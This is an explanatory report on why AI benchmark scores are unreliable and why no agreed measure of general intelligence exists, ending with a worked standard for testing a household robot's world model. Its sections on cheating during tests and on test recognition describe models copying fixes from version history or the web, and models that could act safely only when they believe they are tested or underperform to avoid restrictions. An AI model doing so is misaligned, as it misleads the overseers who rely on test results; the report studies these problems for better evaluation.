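OpenAI replies that any test of a model requires choices about its settings. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its own products, and any developer can switch on the same two settings. Chollet largely accepts this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to every customer. He admits that this creates "a potential parity issue" between developers, but accepts it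 if testers report the settings and the cost.

Both sides have a good case, because the 62.7 per cent is better for comparing Astra with other models under equal conditions, while the 99.9 per cent is better for judging what a customer can get out of it. Mixing the two kinds of score is misleading. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved with retained reasoning, with Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. Astra's score is eight times Sol's when both use the Standard harness, and less than three times Sol's 38.3 per cent when both retain their reasoning.

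Even the last comparison is rough, since Sol's 38.3 per cent comes from the public games and Astra's score from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize calls the semi-private games harder in its paper on the benchmark, but calls the public ones harder in its testing policy. With the official harness, Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which supports the paper. The difference between the two sets also undermines OpenAI's claim that Sol, with its new settings, had overtaken Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. A harness can help a rival too. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with one that Nvidia built.

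### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real repairs to open-source software. In each task, the model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those tasks.

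Most of these tests reject correct work. One requires a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. In another case, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check for all three fixes even though the task describes only one of the bugs.

The 59.4 per cent amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A flawless programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score about 84 per cent. The best model already had 80.9 per cent, so better programming could not earn most of the remaining points. The audit also covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so it would have missed overly lenient tests in the other tasks.

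OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4 per cent) broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1 per cent) broken. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two.

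If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a system that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70 per cent. The best models reached 80.3, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. A model could pass others by a lucky guess, or because it had seen the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24 per cent. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

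Expert authorship does not prevent such faults. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a researcher hours to solve. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the problems a month earlier. Faults can also hide a model's success. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem that several models had solved correctly as misprinted.

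Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. Faulty items like these therefore matter little to someone who wants to know which model is best at mathematics, but they matter more to someone who has set a threshold, such as 80 per cent, at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model that should have reached the threshold may score below it because of the faulty items.

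Impossible questions also do more harm as models improve. If 5 per cent of a benchmark's questions are impossible, they make up a tenth of the failures of a system that scores 50 per cent, and half the failures of one that scores 90 per cent.

### Answers the model has already seen

OpenAI tested SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models. It gave GPT-5 each task's description and official fix, and 15 turns to get each model to reveal any details it had memorized. A judge model rated how much they revealed, and another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix from the task's ID alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that another fix had added.

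Recall of this kind proves that a model saw the answer in training, but does not show how much that raised its score. A better indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning the model remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI does not attribute all 31 solutions to memory. If memory does explain them all, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score on the benchmark had risen in the preceding six months.

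Testers can also check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on questions the developer has not. FrontierMath allows this because OpenAI paid for it and has access to most of the problems, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the exposed problems on the easier tiers and 42 per cent of the held-out ones, which looks like contamination. On the hardest tier the gap was reversed, with the model solving 25 per cent of the exposed problems and 55 per cent of the held-out ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The hardest tier then had only 28 exposed problems and 20 held-out ones, so the comparison there could have detected only a very large effect.

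ARC Prize tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks for the same reason, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking. But neither comparison would reveal that a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games, as Anthropic may have done with Opus 5.

### Cheating during the test

A model that has not memorised an answer may be able to look it up. Some models found the solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks in the projects' own version history, which records later changes to the code. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis therefore dropped the benchmark from its coding index. The Decoder reports that the replacement test changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tool, which had 73. OpenAI stood to gain from the retirement of SWE-bench Pro, on which GPT-5.5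 had scored just 31, but at least one other audit besides OpenAI's also found faults in the benchmark.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, measured the effect of copying on a benchmark score. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the version history or the public web in 63 per cent of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Retrieved fixes had contributed about 55 points, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it retrieved the fix without copying.

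It is hard to say how a tester should count an attempt in which a model cheats. Depending on how it counted cheating, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 45 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on the other 25.

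| Treatment of the 25 cheating attempts | Success rate | Within the 50 per cent horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% | No |
| Leave them out | 45 of 75, or 60% | Yes |
| Count them as successes | 70% | Yes |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the work without cheating, but Cursor's result casts doubt on this. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are easier than the original set and the score is too high. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can satisfy the scorer, which is a real ability but seldom the one a user wants. The cheating rate may matter more than any of the three horizons to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a long job.

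### Models that recognise a test

GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior" in the same passage where it recalled the `edit_only` parameter. It could not see those tests, but it recognized that it was being tested. Gemini 3's unprompted use of ARC's colour code is another sign that a model recognized a test. These two cases don't show how often this happens. Reading a model's reasoning may also miss some cases, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

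A model's recognising that it is being tested does little harm to a test of ability if the model tries its best either way. Its score could still drop if it had a reason to seem weak, such as avoiding restrictions that a high score would bring. Recognition can make a test of conduct nearly worthless. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 20 per cent of the tasks it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2 per cent. If it mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, users will see a rate of 18 per cent. A later version that recognised 99 per cent of tests would have a measured rate of 0.2 per cent, ten times lower, even if it behaved the same way in real work.

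If models get better at recognising tests, as Pachocki expects, a falling rate of bad behaviour in tests could mean that training has worked or that the models more often notice they are being tested. The score alone cannot separate these two explanations.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A test with none of these faults can still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures something other than the ability it is named for. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences. About half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half justify the claim that they measure what they are meant to measure. Some 38 per cent reuse earlier benchmarks or exams, which may not suit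 the new purpose and which models may have been trained on. Only 16 per cent use statistical tests to compare models.

The reviewers turned these failings into a checklist meant to make designers demonstrate construct validity instead of assuming it. A designer who claims to test reasoning would have to say what counts as reasoning, why the questions require it, and whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. The review covers conference papers, so its percentages may not hold for the fewer benchmarks that laboratories quote when they release a model. But the problems with SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath suggest that well-known benchmarks are not much more reliable.

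Defining the ability is the hardest part of testing general intelligence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about whether current systems are intelligent to people using the word for different things, such as performance, reasoning or efficiency. These people can accept the same score and draw opposite conclusions from it. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), ARC Prize replied that even this is no proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic. Most work is neither bounded nor deterministic.

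### How far chance can move a score

Suppose system A solves 30 of 50 tasks, or 60 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind of work that matters, the usual approximation for the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.136

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. The interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. With 500 tasks it would run from about 56 to 64.

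System B solves 35 of the same 50 tasks, or 70 per cent. Because both systems took the same test, only the tasks that one solved and the other failed help show which is better. In the most favourable case for B, it solved everything A did and five tasks more. If the two were equally able, each of those five would be as likely to go to A as to B, and all five would go to the same system one time in sixteen. That is about 6 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even in this case, a ten-point lead on 50 tasks is therefore not enough to tell the two systems apart.

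Many prominent benchmarks are small. The hardest tier of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 points. ARC Prize scores commercial models on 55 semi-private games and publishes the result of a single run. The same model can score higher or lower on a second run because language models generate text partly at random.

A developer that runs a test several times can also pick the best result. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points above the model's true level. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when developers rerun tests under different conditions until the number improves. They were commenting on the launch of GPT-6 Astra. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five published figures after the launch. The FrontierMath score it listed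 for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said most evaluations have a few points of noise. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought the changes were not necessarily gaming, since settings and grading often shift in the last hours before a launch, but he wanted companies to say what they had changed.

### Which errors could common rules remove?

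Testers use different harnesses, and they differ in how they count cheating and report chance. A common rule could keep these differences from hindering comparison, even if people still disputed whether it was the best rule. If every laboratory counted cheating as failure, METR's lowest value might still understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, but other models' scores would understate their abilities in the same way, at least if they cheated about as often.

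Rules could reduce faulty questions and contamination but not eliminate them. Audits find many faults, but the two audits of SWE-bench Pro by OpenAI's agents and engineers disagreed about 49 tasks. Keeping a test's questions secret protects those exact questions, but a developer can still train on any number of similar ones.

No rule can stop a capable model from detecting that it is being tested. Testers can make the test more like real work, but the model may get better at telling the two apart just as quickly. Rules about procedure also can't ensure construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Ten laboratories could use the same harness, audited questions and proper confidence intervals, get the same score for the same model, and still disagree about whether the score measures general intelligence.

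## Why is there no agreed measure of general intelligence?

In February 2026, the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one of two harnesses, but ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI. People on both sides can accept the same test results and still disagree about what general intelligence is, so more data would resolve only part of the disagreement.

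### Is there one thing to measure?

A single score makes most sense if one underlying ability helps with every kind of task. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between tests as 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

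Psychologists sum up this pattern with a general factor, called g, which gives each person the one number that best accounts for all their scores. In the simplest version, if k tests all correlate with one another at r, that number accounts for

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

of the variance, meaning the differences between people's scores. For ten tests and r = 0.5, this is 55 per cent. Real sets of tests usually give 40 to 60 per cent, as Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

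The pattern is one of the best-replicated findings in psychology, but its cause is disputed. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent small skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Across ten such tests, a general factor would account for 55 per cent of the variance, although probably no skill is common to all ten.

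Researchers have since looked for a general factor in AI systems by treating models as the test-takers. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) covered only 29 models and found three factors rather than one. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, as did *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 Oxford master's thesis by Kearns.

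| | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |

The percentages come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. All are higher than the usual figure for people, partly because the tests are more alike than those in a human test battery. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, for example, include nothing on spatial ability. Benchmarks also have far more questions than a person could answer without getting tired, which makes the scores more reliable and the correlations higher. On Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

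The factor may also reflect how much models differ in size. A sample of children aged 5 to 15 would have a very strong general factor, because older children do better at almost everything. Kearns found that the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training, accounts for about 47 per cent of the variation in his largest factor. When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about the level found in people.

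Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but his results only partly support this. In his preferred analysis, which includes size, the dominant factor splits into three main ones, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. That analysis also rescales the scores to allow for tests that are too easy or too hard for some models. When he rescaled the scores and left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have split the factor, and the number of abilities an analyst finds depends on how the analyst adjusts scores near the top and bottom of the scale.

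*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses over 4,000 models on the same leaderboard and reaches a different conclusion. It finds a stable general factor that increases with model size, plus a smaller factor for each of the six benchmarks. Some of the smaller factors trade off against each other. For example, models that use an instruction-following format did better than their general ability would predict on a test of following instructions, and worse on a test of reasoning about long stories.

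Hardy and colleagues also note that many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so they are not independent, just as 4,000 people from a few dozen families would not be. When they ranked the models by the general factor and adjusted for size, type of training and who had submitted each one, about 90 per cent of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent. A general factor may therefore be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to identify the best one.

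Release dates have a similar effect to size, because newer models are better at most things. Krakauer's 90 per cent fell to 77 when he removed the trend over time. On four of the tests, the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released after September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites this fall as evidence that scaling makes models more specialised instead of more general. Four models are far too few to show that, as Krakauer acknowledges, and the share stays above 90 per cent when he analyses all periods together. The newest models also score close to the maximum on some of the older tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

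A third possible cause is shared training data. Most developers train on much of the same internet text and try to improve on the same benchmarks, so their models may have similar strengths for reasons unrelated to a common ability. Researchers could test this by training models of equal size on different texts. If the general factor nearly disappeared, size and data would probably explain most of it.

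Even a clear result would not show whether any system has reached human level. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so if every model gained 20 points on every test, the correlations between test scores would not change. Ilić and Gignac accept this and suggest that "general intelligence" should refer to the pattern of correlations, which can exist among weak systems as well as strong ones. A strong factor would justify ranking models by one number. Epoch's researchers already rank them this way, although they concede in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities.

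### Are people the right yardstick?

Most companies define AGI by comparison with people. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, which describes it as an AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who writes that people often mean an AI that can match human performance at all tasks. Neither specifies whether "humans" means the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

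The case for comparing systems with people is strong. People are the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. Schools, workplaces and laws assume human abilities, so the comparison gives an outsider a rough idea of what a system could do there. It also removes the need to weight every environment a computer can describe, which Legg and Hutter tried to do.

The main argument against using human tests to measure AI is that they rely on abilities occurring together as they usually do in people. A calculus examiner need not check whether a human candidate can remember yesterday's conversation, but does need to check this with a system as uneven as GPT-5. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, mention that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a Mensa Norway IQ test. That score would put a person in about the top 1 per cent, but few people would conclude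 that o3 was more capable overall than 99 per cent of humanity.

Whether a model outperforms people also depends on which human score is used for comparison. ARC Prize's figure of 100 per cent for humans on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average participant solved 66 per cent of the puzzles they attempted. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, which is below the first figure but well above the second.

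Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault think that even 66 per cent is too high. Participants had limited time, earned money for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, so they had a reason to skip puzzles that looked hard. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault's view is plausible, but they overstate the uncertainty when they claim that the true average could be anywhere between 0 and 66 per cent. They also promote their own reasoning test, for which they have very little human data.

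A larger and more representative sample would show how many people Opus 5 outperforms, but researchers would still have to decide whether AGI requires beating the median adult, the median professional or the best person alive. That choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital needs to compare a system with its own doctors, while a ministry estimating effects on employment needs a sample of the whole workforce.

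### Ability, learning or paid work?

A system that had every professional skill but could learn nothing new would rank high on current performance and low on Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.

Supporters of measuring performance can say that users benefit from what a system does, regardless of how it gained the ability. Supporters of measuring learning answer that nobody can list in advance all the tasks a system will face. Both arguments are sound but apply to different uses. Performance matters more to a firm with a fixed set of jobs, while learning matters more to one whose work changes every year.

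A third approach chooses tasks by their economic value. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

Weighting by pay spares researchers from choosing the weights, but it has odd effects. In an economy of 60 care workers earning £25,000 each and 40 accountants earning £50,000 each, an AI that could replace only the accountants would cover 40 per cent of the jobs but 57 per cent of the pay, so it would count as transformative. If the care workers' pay rose to £40,000, the AI's share of pay would fall to 45 per cent and it would no longer qualify, although the AI itself had not changed. Unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, gets no weight.

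### The AGI clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify how to measure value, how much work counts as "most", or which humans to compare against. These gaps became a practical problem because a contract depended on the term AGI.

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Their agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because that would have cut off Microsoft's access, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration. Fletcher and Khan report that, according to leaked documents, the two companies had agreed that OpenAI's technology could count as AGI only after it had generated $100 billion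 in profits.

A profit threshold is easier to verify than "most economically valuable work", but it measures profit rather than capability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mainly from advertising, and Fletcher and Khan observe that nobody calls Google's search engine AGI. A truly general system that its developer gave away would never meet the threshold. Fletcher and Khan also find it unclear how anyone would decide which profits a system had "generated", and they suspect that such a threshold rewards the companies for postponing the question and keeping definitions vague.

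Others had reasons to say that AGI had already arrived. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two later versions were a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Microsoft's rights to those models would have been in doubt.

The companies have since resolved their conflict by making their terms depend less on AGI and more on fixed dates and sums of money, without agreeing how to measure AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed one. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a fixed total.

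### Does the inner process matter?

Chen and colleagues judge machines by what they do, just as people judge one another's intelligence without inspecting brains. They argue that it is unfair to dismiss a machine's answers if the same answers would count as evidence of intelligence in a person.

Critics reply that the two cases differ. We formed the concept of intelligence by observing people. Because people share a similar biology, we can reasonably assume that a colleague's good answers come from the same kind of process as our own. A language model is a designed system that learns to predict text, and it may reach a good answer in a very different way.

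Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has tested this objection. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "If 'abcd' changes to 'abce', what does 'ijkl' change to?" They then repeated the puzzles with a reordered alphabet, which they showed to the test-taker. People still did well, but the models did much worse, which suggests that the models had relied partly on their familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it could run code.

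Those models are now old, but the method is still useful because it makes a dispute about inner processes testable. If a system relies on shortcuts, it should fail when the task is changed so that they no longer work. Someone who judges intelligence by behaviour can accept that failure as evidence, because failing a task is also behaviour.

Some critics would not change their minds even if a system passed every such test. Searle, for example, used his Chinese room argument to claim that a system could pass without understanding anything. An employer or regulator who only wants to know what a system will do does not need to settle whether it understands.

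### Has AGI arrived?

Chen and colleagues look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their three levels. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly the standard of the Turing test. The second requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues consider the first two levels met and do not require the third, since almost nobody would then count as intelligent. They conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

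The point about the third level is hard to dispute. The second is more doubtful because it relies on achievements that are impressive in a person. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also learn a colleague's name and remember it next week. Researchers have to test separately whether a language model can do so. Chen and colleagues regard many typical features of human thinking as inessential to intelligence.

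*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because many people use "AGI" for a particular level of ability. A ten-year-old has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, but a machine with the same abilities would not outperform people at most paid work. They could therefore be right about general intelligence even if no machine yet met OpenAI's definition of AGI.

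ARC Prize uses a different standard in refusing to call GPT-6 Astra AGI. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By this standard, a perfect score on a set of bounded games shows only that the designers need to look for other tasks. The standard is usefully demanding because a single gap in ability is enough to fail it. However, any pass is provisional, because someone may find a new gap later. The standard could also deny the label to a system that did nearly all jobs better than people but had one harmless weakness.

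Others use a narrower standard. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some systems may already have reached a kind of AGI, and said that Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers. She has a commercial interest in the claim, and coding is only one skill.

Better tests could settle several of these points, such as whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar job over months or handle work that has no clear rules. Success would greatly weaken ARC Prize's objection about bounded games, but if the model failed, Chen and colleagues could still say that they never required either ability.

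### Should researchers drop the aim?

Some researchers conclude that the term "AGI" does more harm than good. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it makes people believe they are working towards the same goal when they may not be. They also argue that a vague goal encourages bad science, because almost any improvement can count as progress and no result can count as failure, and that it makes the choice of whose needs AI should serve look like a technical matter. They recommend pursuing several specific goals at once and involving more of the people AI will affect in choosing them.

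The argument is most convincing about testing. A hospital that wants software to find tumours in scans can specify which errors it will tolerate, and a tester can then check the software against those limits. Nobody can do this for AGI without first choosing one of the disputed definitions. Krakauer makes the related suggestion that researchers describe the dimensions along which people, animals and machines are capable instead of asking how close a machine is to general intelligence.

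Defenders of the goal can reply that its vagueness is a reason to define it better, as Hendrycks and colleagues and researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to do. They can also argue that generality itself matters. A system that can program, persuade and plan may be able to do things that three separate systems could not, and tests for narrow goals might never cover the combination.

The arguments against pursuing AGI are also weaker as arguments against measuring it. A government may think OpenAI and Google DeepMind should build something else, but while they are trying to build general systems, it has reason to want to know how far they have got.

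## What would a standard evaluation have to specify?

People who disagree about general intelligence could still agree on how to test a narrower ability and report the result. A standard for such a test would have to specify the ability claimed, the source and renewal of the tasks, the harness and permitted tools, the compute budget, the human baseline, the scoring and its uncertainty, the format of the report, who runs the test, and how they correct its faults. If any of these is left open, two testers can both follow the standard and still get different results for the same system.

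### A test for a household robot

Suppose a company sells a robot that clears tables, and promises that it will drop or knock over something in no more than, say, 2 per cent of tasks. Its engineers keep producing new versions of the control software. Trying them all on real robots is slow and breaks glasses, so the company wants to run each version in a world model first and approve only those that do well there. The test has to establish whether the company can rely on the world model for this.

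| Matter to settle | In the robot test |
|---|---|
| Ability claimed | Telling whether a software version exceeds the 2 per cent limit when this robot clears tableware in home kitchens, with no people or pets within reach |
| Tasks | Three in each of 100 kitchen layouts that the developer has not seen; the tester replaces 25 layouts a year |
| Harness and tools | One fixed version of the world model, a scan of each kitchen, and one program that spots drops in the generated videos |
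| Compute budget | 3,000 rollouts for each software version |
| Human baseline | Engineers who decide after watching 50 tasks on a real robot |
| Scoring and uncertainty | The world model approves a version if it predicts drops in at most 1 per cent of tasks. To pass, it must approve none of 60 bad versions and at least 32 of 40 good ones |
| Report | The verdict, all the counts, the settings, the permitted use and who paid |
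| Who runs it | An independent laboratory, which also chooses the kitchens and the software versions |
| Corrections | A public list of faults, and a new score for every result that a fault could have changed |

The tester finds out which versions are bad by running each of them 300 times on real robots. These runs need many different kitchens, because tasks in the same kitchen tend to go well or badly together. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

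effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of tasks, m the number in each kitchen, and ρ the correlation between results in the same kitchen. If ρ is 0.1, 300 tasks in 100 kitchens are worth 250 independent ones, but 300 tasks in three kitchens are worth only about 28.

A version counts as bad if it drops something in at least 15 of its 300 tasks, or 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the version's true rate is very probably above the limit. A version with at most one drop counts as good. Testing all 100 versions takes 30,000 real tasks. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or 50 hours for each of 20 robots.

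How low an error rate a test can establish depends on the number of bad versions tested, not the number of tasks. If the world model wrongly approved one bad version in 20, it would judge 60 bad versions without a mistake about 4.6 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A tester who sees no mistakes in 60 can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the model wrongly approves fewer than 5 per cent of bad versions. With only ten bad versions and no mistakes, the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the same confidence. Most published comparisons between world models and real robots cover fewer policies than that.

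The calculation assumes that the 60 bad versions resemble the bad software the company will actually produce. The laboratory can use old versions and make others by loosening the grip or delaying the camera image. If nearly all 60 have a loose grip, the test reveals little about delayed images. The world model must also approve 32 good versions, because otherwise it could pass by rejecting everything. Versions with 2 to 14 drops count as neither good nor bad. Leaving them out of the score makes the test easier than real use, so the report should list the world model's decisions on them.

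The compute budget has to be the same in the test and in use. If the engineers later ran 30 rollouts instead of 3,000, even a perfect world model would have about a 21 per cent chance of showing no drops for a version with a 5 per cent drop rate. Tests of language models need similar limits. dcod.ch's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) mentions a cap of 500,000 weighted tokens, which stops one system from beating another by using more computation. But extra rollouts reduce only chance errors, so even a million would not show a slip if glasses never slip in the world model.

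The baseline matters because the company already has a way of approving software. If its engineers approve a version that drops at most one object in 50 real tasks, they will approve a version with a 5 per cent drop rate about 28 per cent of the time. A world model that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would be much better, but a standard that demanded perfection would reject it and leave the worse method in place.

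Two further rules come from *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for testing language models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises testers to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. For the robot, two people could label 500 generated videos, at least 100 of them with drops, and the grading program would have to find 95 per cent of the drops.

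The network also advises testers not to adjust a system on the data they use for the final result, and calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. In the robot test, the developer could tune the world model on other software versions in other kitchens. Splitting only the individual tasks would not be enough, because the model could then learn a kitchen's peculiarities during tuning and be tested in the same kitchen.

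Approved versions still need a real-world check before release. Each could do 300 supervised tasks, and the company would withdraw it at the eleventh drop. A version exactly at the 2 per cent limit would fail through bad luck about 4 per cent of the time, while a version with a 5 per cent drop rate would pass about 11 per cent of the time. If the world model wrongly approves no more than 5 per cent of versions with that higher drop rate, fewer than one in 100 of them will pass both the world model and the real trial. The company still saves time, because versions the world model rejects never need a real trial.

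### Validation for a stated use

Passing this test would not show that the world model is valid in general, because it might predict wet glasses on a wooden table correctly and still be wrong about toys on a carpet. Zhang and colleagues hold that the evidence needed should depend on what people use a model for. For concept art, the pictures only need to be convincing. A simulation for planning infrastructure needs correct geometry and physics, and a planner inside a robot needs repeated tests in varied real conditions.

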